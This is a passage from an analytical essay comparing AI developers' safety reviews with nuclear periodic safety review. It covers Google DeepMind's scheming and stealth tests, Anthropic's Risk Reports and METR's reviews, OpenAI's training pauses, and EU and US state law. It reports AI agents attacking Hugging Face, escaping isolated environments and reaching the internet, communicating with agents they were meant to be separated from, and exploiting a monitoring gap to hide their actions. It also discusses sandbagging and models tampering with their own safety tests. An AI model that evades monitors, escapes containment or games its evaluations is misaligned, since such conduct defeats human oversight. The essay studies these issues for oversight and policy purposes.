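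Suppose that one number could measure an ability. Let *T* be the alert threshold, *L* the critical level, *g* the greatest improvement possible before the next test, and *e* the most by which a test might underestimate a model. The assumption is safe if

*g* + *e* < *L* − *T*.

If the alert threshold is 60 and the critical level is 80, the margin is 20 points. Models that improve by four points a month gain 16 points between tests four months apart, which is within the margin. If they improve by six points a month, they gain 24, and a model that scored 59 could have a successor at 83 before the next test. The margin can also be too small at the slower pace if the test underestimates the model by five points, since 16 + 5 = 21. Better tools can have the same effect as a better model if they let people get more out of the same model than the testers did.

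Google DeepMind relied on this assumption for its update in May 2025, about six weeks after the original release. The March version had reached the alert threshold for assisting cyberattacks, so the company repeated some of its cybersecurity tests on the new version and found it still below the critical level. In the other areas, including scheming, it used the March results. Focusing on the known problem was reasonable, but it could not reveal unexpected changes in the areas the company did not retest.

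Deep Think put more strain on the assumption. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been below the alert threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind's tests found that Deep Think, whose model card came out about four months after Gemini 2.5 Pro's release, had passed that threshold. At first, the company could not rule out that Deep Think had also reached the critical level, but further analysis confirmed that it had not. By the company's account, the assumption held, but the margin was too small for its testers to be sure straight away. They found this out by testing Deep Think instead of relying on the earlier result.

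Google DeepMind then revised its critical levels and how it assesses them. It reported that Gemini 3 Pro was below the new alert threshold for these weapons, even though the model did better than Deep Think on part of a biology benchmark. The company considered the new approach better matched to real-world harm and kept its protective measures. An outsider cannot tell from the two results whether the risk fell or only the assessment method changed. Publishing both models' results under both sets of rules would help clarify this.

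Barrett and colleagues point out that if staff use Gemini to help write tests and monitoring software, its mistakes or deliberate changes could make a later model look safer than it is. They rated the plausibility of this as low to moderate but rising. Nuclear inspectors have no comparable problem, because a reactor does not help build the instruments used to inspect its replacement.

In the April 2026 edition of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind says it may test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if rapid progress makes the margin inadequate. It also says a new version needs a full reassessment if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and the company believes the change could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. In November 2025, it had described only the condition about capabilities and performance. The added condition may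 avoid unnecessary work, but it gives more weight to the judgement of the company that wants to release the model.

### Triggers, monitoring and limits

Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers maintain a safety case for as long as they use the system, as operators do in aviation, rail and nuclear energy. They say developers should set review triggers, such as a model update, a jump in measured ability, a new use or new information about threats. Developers should also monitor the system in use for odd behaviour, near misses and changes in test scores, and revise the risk assessment accordingly. Finally, they should limit the case's validity to a particular model version, setting and level of ability. The reviewers warn that without these measures, even a good case will gradually become unreliable without anyone noticing.

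Such limits might have been useful for Gemini. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the new model succeeded almost every time on three situational awareness tests that no earlier model had solved consistently. The model did not reach the alert threshold, because its results on other tests were inconsistent, and its stealth was similar to Gemini 3 Pro's. Under the 2025 argument, the model would still be safe if it lacked enough stealth.

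But the argument now depended more heavily on the stealth tests, and the reviewers thought only two of these provided meaningful support. If Phuong and colleagues had set a trigger for revisiting the case the first time a later model consistently solved a test that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not, Google DeepMind would have had to do so by February 2026 at the latest. It would have had to explain whether the evidence on stealth was now strong enough by itself, though it would not have had to withdraw the model. EDF's limit on cracked bricks at Hunterston B worked in a similar way.

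The company's April 2026 framework gives the tests a clearer role in its decisions than they had in 2025. It introduces "tracked capability levels" for risks that are significant but fall short of the critical levels, including one for stealth and situational awareness. If a model reaches this level, Google DeepMind must find the remaining risk acceptable before releasing it or putting it to high-risk use internally. However, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the new edition, calls the level's definition "notably vague" and notes that it is unclear which tests would show that a model had reached it.

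## Anthropic's Risk Reports and OpenAI's halted training runs

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a review of their risks every three to six months and keeps the models in use while it writes the review. OpenAI halted training of its most capable models twice in late summer 2026, after events exposed weaknesses in its safeguards. Each time, it resumed training once it judged that it had done enough to fix them.

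### A report every three to six months

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.0, which introduced the Risk Reports, took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic had revised it four times by 8 July, when version 3.4 took effect.

Each report has a coverage date up to 30 days before publication, which works like the cut-off date of a nuclear review. Anthropic must cover every model it has publicly released by then. It must also cover a model that only its staff use if the risks from misalignment or automated research could be significantly greater than those in an earlier report. Any internal model doing large-scale, fully autonomous research meets this condition.

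For each threat, Anthropic estimates the risk that remains after its safeguards. It then assesses the overall risk and explains whether the benefits of its models justify that risk. It also describes which safeguards have changed since the previous report and whether its decisions to use new models internally still look reasonable. Similar models can share an analysis if Anthropic justifies the grouping, as similar reactors share one in France.

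Anthropic's policy requires it to show that the benefits justify the risk, which it could do without adopting a cheap safeguard that ALARP would require. The policy provides for outside reviewers to recommend further ways of reducing risk, but Anthropic has not committed to adopting them.

Some Anthropic staff draft the report and others criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve it and inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help oversee the company. The board and the Trust need to approve the report only if Anthropic's decision relies heavily on the argument that other developers are creating similar risks anyway.

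Outside review is required either when the Trust requests it or when the report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that an outside researcher could not judge its conclusions. The reviewers see the removed material and can publish their disagreements, but they cannot block a model.

A model is "highly capable" if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. This would happen if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubled for reasons that plausibly include automation. For example, if developers normally used three times as much computing power each year and used it three times as efficiently, their effective computing power would grow by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9 a year. At double the pace, they would make two years' progress in one year,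 and their effective computing power would grow by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81.

Anthropic said in its August 2026 report that AI was making its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Even doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

Anthropic had revised this threshold in July to make clear that it would not be crossed if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI. Anthropic reasoned that progress might then continue at the same rate rather than accelerate. That is sensible if the aim is to detect runaway progress, but it also means that outside review is required in fewer cases. Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting the Trust, whereas EDF needed ONR's agreement to run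 the reactor when it raised its limit on cracked bricks at Hunterston B.

The company has also found that reviews can be too frequent. Its first policy, in 2023, required capability tests every three months. It completed one round three days late because its staff wanted better results (Anthropic, 2026). In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months because it had found that three months left too little time to test thoroughly and improve its methods. A full Risk Report, which covers every threat and every model, would take longer than these tests.

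### Models released between reports

Anthropic publishes a system card, which describes a model and its test results, with each new model. In the cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, it warned that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had reached the threshold then in force for automated AI research, and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it liked. It therefore promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so that a gain in capability, instead of a set date, would trigger each review.

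Anthropic had already written a trial report of this kind, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. In it, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | Anthropic publishes the pilot report, covering Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 |
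| 10 February 2026 | It publishes a sabotage report on Opus 4.6 |
| Late February 2026 | It publishes the first Risk Report |
| June 2026 | It introduces Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 15 July 2026 | Coverage date of the second Risk Report |
| Late July 2026 | It releases Claude Opus 5 |
| 14 August 2026 | It publishes the second Risk Report |
| 22 September 2026 | It releases Claude Opus 5.5 |

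The second Risk Report met the six-month limit, but Anthropic released Opus 5 between the report's coverage date and its publication. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) wrote that a one-month gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed "like quite a while".

Under the current policy, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has analysed publicly. For a riskier internal model, it has 30 days to publish the analysis after deciding that the model qualifies. The analysis covers only that model and does not reopen the whole Risk Report.

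This trigger could miss gradual change, because a risk analysis in a system card resets the comparison. Suppose Anthropic counted a gain of 15 points on some scale as significant, and released four models that each improved by 10. If each system card contained a risk analysis, none of the models would trigger a separate analysis, even though the last would be 40 points above the starting point. The next Risk Report should show the total gain. ONR's interim reviews guard against the same problem at nuclear plants.

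A periodic report has to cover more than model releases. In the August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It also disclosed an internal system called Model 2, which it did not plan to release.

The Next Web considered a different disclosure more serious. Anthropic uses filters called classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. It introduced models with these safeguards in May 2025, but for the next eleven months it did not run the filters on conversations with contractors. Anthropic published its first Risk Report about nine months into that period.

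Exposing this gap required checking that the filters were running everywhere Anthropic intended. A better estimate of the models' abilities would not have exposed it. Nuclear reviewers walk round a plant to make the same kind of check. Anthropic promises to keep its practices in line with its Risk Reports or to report noteworthy departures, but it can only report the departures it knows about.

### METR's reviews

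METR reviewed the pilot report after seeing drafts with and without the redactions. It agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), published the same day as the report. Anthropic had argued that the assessment would hold for future models within stated limits, which are similar to the validity limits of a nuclear safety case.

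The next review led to changes. METR (2026) assessed the 11 February version of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, then a revised version that Anthropic supplied on 3 March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly, though more analysis would have improved some parts.

METR was more critical of the first full Risk Report. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Claude model, posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. In a review published on 8 May, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic planned to revise the section, and METR's updated review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, took the expected changes into account but reached the same conclusion.

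METR's finding does not mean that the risk was high, since a poorly supported conclusion can still be true. But a safety case is meant to support its conclusion. A nuclear operator whose case failed in this way could expect ONR to ask for more work before giving permission, whereas Anthropic could keep Opus 4.6 in use without satisfying METR.

The review was also becoming outdated by the time it came out, about ten weeks after the Risk Report. METR noted that its findings did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model. After the August report, METR took 67 days to publish its review of the misalignment section and 83 days to publish its review of the automated research section, according to METR's *Updates* (2026). Opus 5.5 came out before either review. METR did evaluate Opus 5.5 before its release, so reviews of older models were not the only outside check on it.

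Anthropic's formal process asks outside reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a report. METR's review of the pilot is the only one known to have come out less than 30 days after the report was published. It may help for reviewers to start before the company publishes, as METR did for the pilot. The policy includes a similar aim for the future, which is to finish the outside review before the board and the Trust consider the report.

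METR has judged Anthropic's arguments and also tested its safeguards directly. In early 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) and found several new vulnerabilities. Such testing is closer to a plant inspection than a document review, and could reveal faults that Anthropic did not know to mention.

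### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Before version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The 2025 edition allowed it to deploy a model only if the model was far enough below the relevant danger threshold or the required safeguards were in place. If Anthropic could not introduce those safeguards immediately, it had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime.

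Anthropic withdrew this commitment because the total risk depends on several developers. It argues that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and it could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. It concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic still commits to delaying development in some circumstances. If it has a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may resume earlier if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every relevant competitor has strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good. Since April, the policy has also stated explicitly that Anthropic may pause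 in other situations but does not have to.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, objects that the new policy is a plan rather than a set of commitments. Anthropic now publishes the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals it describes as ambitious but achievable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic says missing these goals would "reflect poorly" on it but does not treat them as hard commitments.

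Anthropic's argument has some force for a voluntary promise. A nuclear operator could not use it, because ONR applies the same duties to every operator and a competitor gains nothing by ignoring them. Anthropic thinks that outside bodies should ideally decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. Until they do, the conditions for a delay depend on Anthropic's view of its competitors, and it admits it will often have too little information about them.

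OpenAI's pauses are a small test of the argument. They show that a leading developer can stop for a time without waiting for the others, and that the others may not stop, since Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on the third day of OpenAI's September pause. But OpenAI stopped for only days or weeks, so we cannot infer from this how a developer would fare if it had to wait six months for adequate safeguards.

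### From the Hugging Face attack to the August pause

OpenAI had already restricted one model before the company's better-known incidents. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, reported that a model trained to work on tasks for long periods had failed in new ways during limited internal use. None of the company's existing pre-deployment tests had caught these failures. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests from what it had learned and improved its monitoring, then restored limited access.

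Earlier that month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. In response, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-capable tools on its research computers. It then built a more restricted way to run code, and assessed each type of work before letting it resume.

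On 7 August, OpenAI determined that its forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own safety framework. It announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while it tried smaller ones and looked for more evidence that its models would behave as intended.

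OpenAI introduced a much faster form of review at the same time, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Software monitors a model as it produces each piece of text and passes possible problems to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

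The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing used by the models it covers. It gives OpenAI a review trigger that works in about an hour, far faster than any scheduled report. The trigger is useful only for dangers that the software can detect in models still running under OpenAI's control.

The company restarted its largest run on 28 August. On 9 September, Lehane (2026) wrote on OpenAI's behalf in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company would slow or stop work it could not safeguard, and called for mandatory national safety requirements. OpenAI had to stop again eleven days later.

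### The September pause and the training safety case

On 20 September, a model OpenAI was training used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The error was in the system that translates website names into network addresses, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI says it contained the incident. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models.

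OpenAI tightened its network restrictions after the Hugging Face attack, but a model still found a way through. A developer that repairs the weakness exposed by one event may leave others in place. This is the main disadvantage of waiting for events to force a review.

Eight days into the pause, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these documents would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star". It doubts that a safety case for an AI model can yet be as rigorous as one for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour can appear each time the models become more capable.

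The guidelines would require a developer to show, in general terms, that:

- it is not rewarding the model for cheating or other unwanted behaviour
- the model cannot escape from the isolated computer systems in which it trains
- staff would notice dangerous behaviour in time to stop the run
- reliable records would survive for an investigation.

According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should check the training data and repeatedly test the isolation with versions of the model taken from the training run. They should also measure how often the model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level at which this would block further progress. That last measure would help with sandbagging, which Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro did not rule out.

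These conditions apply while a training run is still changing the weights, so they are closer to modification control than to a PSR. The documents also cover only reinforcement learning. A developer would need separate arguments for using the finished model internally or releasing it.

### Restarting on 1 October

The September pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI explained its evidence publicly on 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

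OpenAI had used teams of AI agents to attack its own research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and configuration mistakes, escaped from their isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the internet. They also found ways to communicate with agents they were supposed to be separated from. OpenAI fixed the flaws, barred internet access and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It also reported that its agents had not found a way to reach the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding what they were doing.

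One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data-compression program. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had corrected the error in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. The flaw could therefore still make OpenAI's systems unsafe, and a review of changes to OpenAI's own models would not have found it.

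OpenAI did more than repair the September error, and it disclosed results that were unfavourable to it. The agents found no easy hidden route, but a difficult one could still exist, and a later model may be better at finding routes than the models that did the testing. OpenAI now repeats these tests continuously, which should help with the second problem.

On 22 October, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research reported on a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting the safeguards it was using, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

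OpenAI has since made its reviews more regular. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, it says a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before release. It reports that it has introduced safety cases, now trains frontier models without live internet access, and has held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. IT之家 reports that staff can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

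### Who can refuse, and what stops

| | British PSR | Anthropic's Risk Report | OpenAI's September pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the review | The calendar, normally every ten years | The calendar, every three to six months | A model's access to the internet |
| Who carries it out | The operator | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who can refuse to accept the result | ONR | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, and sometimes the board and the Trust | OpenAI |
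| What stops meanwhile | Normally nothing, unless the operator finds a serious problem | Nothing, unless Anthropic chooses to stop | Training, evaluation and internal use of the most capable models |

In all three, the organisation being reviewed carries out most of the review itself, which is reasonable because it knows its own systems best. But if its argument is poor, ONR can ultimately shut the plant, while METR can only publish its criticism and hope that the company responds. Some developers now have legal duties to assess and report risks, which the next section covers, but Anthropic and OpenAI made the decisions described here under their own policies.

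OpenAI now also provides for some internal separation. A Safety Advisory Group may review the company's decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Anthropic has its board and the Trust. These bodies could resist commercial pressure better than the team that built a model, but they are still part of the organisation that wants to use it.

OpenAI's pause was stricter than a normal PSR because it halted training runs, whereas a reactor usually keeps operating during its review. It was closer to the outage at Hunterston B, except that EDF needed ONR's permission to restart. OpenAI approved its own restart on 1 October and published its reasons 22 days later.

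## Legal duties to renew a model's risk assessment

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers of the most advanced AI models to assess the models' risks and report on them. Most of these duties arise when a developer releases or changes a model, so they resemble modification control more than periodic safety review. The European rules are the most detailed, and they also set some fixed intervals.

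### What the AI Act requires and what the Code adds

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which means a risk of large-scale harm specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A model falls into this group by default if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 55 states the main duties in general terms. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) explains in detail how a developer can meet them.

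| Subject | The AI Act | The Code's Safety and Security chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Full assessment before release, after material changes and, for some models, every six months |
| Documents | Keep technical documentation up to date | Give the regulator a Model Report and update it |
| Serious incidents | Report without undue delay | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
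| The developer's own risk procedures | No set interval for reviewing them | Assess them at least every 12 months |

The Code is voluntary. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may show compliance with the Act in other ways. The Code's drafters warn that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

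The experts who led the drafting expected the Code to go out of date too. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they recommended that the European Commission review it regularly, for example every two years.

### The Model Report and the changes that reopen it

Before releasing a model, the developer assesses its systemic risks in full and submits the results in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report covers the model's versions, system prompt, test results and safeguards. The developer must also justify in the report why the risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. A nuclear operator would call these conditions validity limits.

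The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The drafters give these examples:

- one of the listed conditions has come about
- the model's capabilities, tendencies or access to tools have changed materially, for instance through further training
- people are using the model in materially different ways
- the model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss
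- new developments suggest that the original tests or risk assessment were materially inaccurate.

The list covers changes to the model as well as new knowledge about an unchanged model. Weakened safeguards are not listed separately, but they would count if the justification relied on them.

The deadline depends on how the need for an update arises. If the developer plans a change that calls for an update, it must finish the full assessment and the updated report before releasing the change, though it can reuse any parts of the earlier assessment that still apply. If the developer discovers a problem after release, such as a new jailbreak, it need only finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time". Either way, it must give the AI Office the new report within five business days of approving it internally.

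The rule for planned changes could slow a developer down considerably. The drafters consider 20 business days, or four weeks, long enough for testers to do most kinds of evaluation. OpenAI updated GPT-4o about once every ten weeks. If every update had been material, testing alone could have taken four of those ten weeks.

The rule for discovered problems is looser, and it creates some of the danger seen at Fukushima Daiichi, where TEPCO took no precautions while experts studied a worrying result. The Code partly addresses this by requiring a developer that no longer considers the risks acceptable to restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and reassess it before going ahead. But the developer itself decides whether the risks are acceptable, and it can leave the model in use while it decides.

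### The six-month update and the yearly assessment

For its most capable models on the market, a developer must give the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months, based on another full assessment. There are three exceptions. The developer can skip the update if:

- the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed since the last report
- it will release a more capable model in less than a month
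- the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer, under the rule described below, for every systemic risk the developer has identified.

The Code departs most from nuclear practice in its exception for unchanged models. A nuclear operator must review its plant's safety every ten years, even if nobody has modified the plant. Under the Code, new knowledge about an unchanged model leads to an update only if the developer notices it and considers it important enough.

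The six-month rule is more useful when a developer has made many small changes. Perhaps no single change was material enough to require an update, but the exception to the rule doesn't apply if the model's capabilities have changed at all, so the developer has to assess the combined effect of the changes. ONR's interim reviews have the same purpose at British nuclear plants.

The exception for imminent successors means the developer does not have to reassess a model that will soon no longer be the most capable. The drafters did not specify what happens if the new release is delayed by several months.

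The yearly assessment covers the developer's framework, its written procedures for managing systemic risk. The developer checks whether the procedures suit its current models and those it expects over the next 12 months, and whether its staff have followed them. If staff have not followed them, the developer must record why, and plan remedies if the problem could recur. This assessment is the part of the Code closest to a PSR, because the drafters expect the framework to stay at least "state-of-the-art", much as a nuclear operator compares its plant with modern standards. A thorough check like this might have revealed that Anthropic was not running its biological weapons filters on contractors' conversations.

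The assessment is due 12 months after the developer puts a model on the market, or sooner if a serious incident or another development casts doubt on the framework. The developer must give the AI Office any updated framework within five business days of approving it, but does not have to send the assessment itself.

### Models that are similarly safe or safer

A developer can give a model lighter treatment by showing that it is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model". The comparison applies to one systemic risk at a time. The new model must score no higher than the reference on suitable quick tests, except for negligible differences or minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. The developer must also not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause harm, or know of any other difference that would materially increase the risk.

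The developer must still write a Model Report justifying the comparison with the reviewed model, but it doesn't need outside evaluators for any risk for which the new model qualifies. If the model qualifies for every risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates. A smaller, cheaper version of the reviewed model could qualify, but not a much more capable successor.

A reference model must normally have been through the full assessment itself. This should stop a developer from comparing each new model with the last lightly reviewed one until the small differences add up to a large one. However, a model released before the Code was published in July 2025 can serve as a reference without a Model Report if the developer knows enough about it and has no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. Gemini 2.5 Pro was released early enough to qualify, although outside reviewers found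 that its safety case for scheming did not support its conclusion. The exception will matter less as these older models fall further behind the frontier.

If the reference model loses its status, perhaps because someone finds a serious jailbreak, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete the work it skipped. That is a long time for an AI model. Google DeepMind's researchers expected their whole safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro to cover its successors for only four months.

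### The Commission's powers and their first use

A developer doesn't need the AI Office's approval to release a model, but the Commission has had enforcement powers over these models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, run its own tests on a model, require measures to reduce risk and, in extreme cases, have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

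It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq reports that one set concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data.

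On 6 November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their models had escaped from test environments, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. This weakens any reporting deadline that starts when the developer becomes aware of an incident.

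The Commission received the replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. The Commission had not yet fined either company or restricted a model over the incidents.

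The cases may depend on whether the Act covers models that are still in testing. Some lawyers think it applies only to models on the market. Punto Informatico reports that a Commission official told journalists it would not enforce the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market. On that view, a developer that weakened its test environment would not break the rules until a model escaped.

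### One model over twelve months

Suppose a developer has signed the Code and releases its first covered model, Larch, on 1 March 2027. The table below shows what the developer must do over the next year, ignoring public holidays.

| Date | Event | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | Release | Approve its framework by 15 February; finish the full assessment before release; give the AI Office the Model Report by 1 March |
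| 3 May | New safety filter | Update the Model Report before the change only if the new filter materially undermines the justification |
| 12 July | Update that makes Larch better at finding software flaws | Finish a full assessment and updated report before release; give the report to the AI Office within five business days of approving it |
| 6 September | Staff learn that a Larch agent has broken into another company's computers | Report the incident by 11 September, then at least every four weeks until it is resolved; update the Model Report within a reasonable time |
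| 14 February 2028 | More capable successor | Finish a full assessment of the new model and provide its Model Report by that day |
| 1 March 2028 | First anniversary | Have assessed the framework |

At the first release, the AI Office can allow the developer to submit the full Model Report up to 15 business days late, by 22 March, if it considers that the developer is acting in good faith. The developer must still provide an interim version containing its justification for the risks without delay.

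In May, what the developer must do depends on how the new filter performs in a test. Suppose that, under the Model Report, the justification fails if the filter blocks fewer than 99% of dangerous biology requests. If the new filter blocks 99.3%, the developer only has to keep its own records current in case the AI Office asks for them. If it blocks 97%, the developer must complete a full assessment and update the report before it can switch filters.

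The developer should start testing for the July update by 14 June to allow the suggested 20 business days. If it approves the new report on 9 July, the AI Office must receive the report by 16 July.

The September incident is a serious cybersecurity breach, so the developer has five days under the Code to submit an initial report. The limit would be two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. If the developer resolves the incident on 20 October, its final report is due by 19 December. The incident could also bring forward the framework assessment.

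No six-monthly update falls due during the year. The first would have been due on 1 September, but the July report moved the date to 16 January 2028. If the developer provides another updated report on 15 October because of the incident, the date moves to 15 April 2028, after the successor's release. By then, Larch will no longer be one of the developer's most capable models, but the developer must still respond to material changes and incidents for as long as it offers Larch. In this example, only the framework assessment is required simply because time has passed.

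### California, New York and Illinois

In September 2025, California became the first American state to pass a law specifically on frontier AI safety, SB 53, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York finalised its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the act closely resembles California's law in many respects. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July.

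| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| New or substantially modified model | Publish a transparency report by the time of release | The same | Publish a transparency report before release |
| Fixed intervals | Review the framework yearly; send the state summaries of risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Review the framework yearly | Update the framework yearly; have an independent audit yearly |

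The yearly duties apply only to large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California's transparency report is a public summary of the model's abilities, intended uses and risk assessments, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Unlike the European Model Report, it does not have to set out the conditions under which the developer's conclusions would fail.

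The developer of Larch would have to publish a transparency report for the original model and for its successor. It would need one for the July update only if it considered the updated model "substantially modified". The May filter might not count as a modification at all, since it works outside the model's weights.

The penalties are also much smaller than in Europe. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists maximum penalties of $1 million per violation in California and, in New York, $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

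Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring an annual audit. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that each large developer must retain an independent third party to audit its compliance. Anthropic released at least four major models between February and September 2026, so an annual auditor would often review models that the company had already superseded. But the auditor could still check whether the company followed its own procedures, which tend to last longer than any one model.

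### Who decides what is "substantial"

None of the three states sets a numerical test for a substantial modification. SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report. A developer that wants to avoid reporting could set a high threshold or split a large change into several small ones.

An honest developer could also misclassify a change, because it has to decide before it knows all the effects. Under a law like SB 53, OpenAI might have decided in good faith that its April 2025 update to GPT-4o needed no report. The European test has a similar weakness, since the developer judges whether a change is "material", but the AI Office can at least check that judgement against a list of the developer's own conditions.

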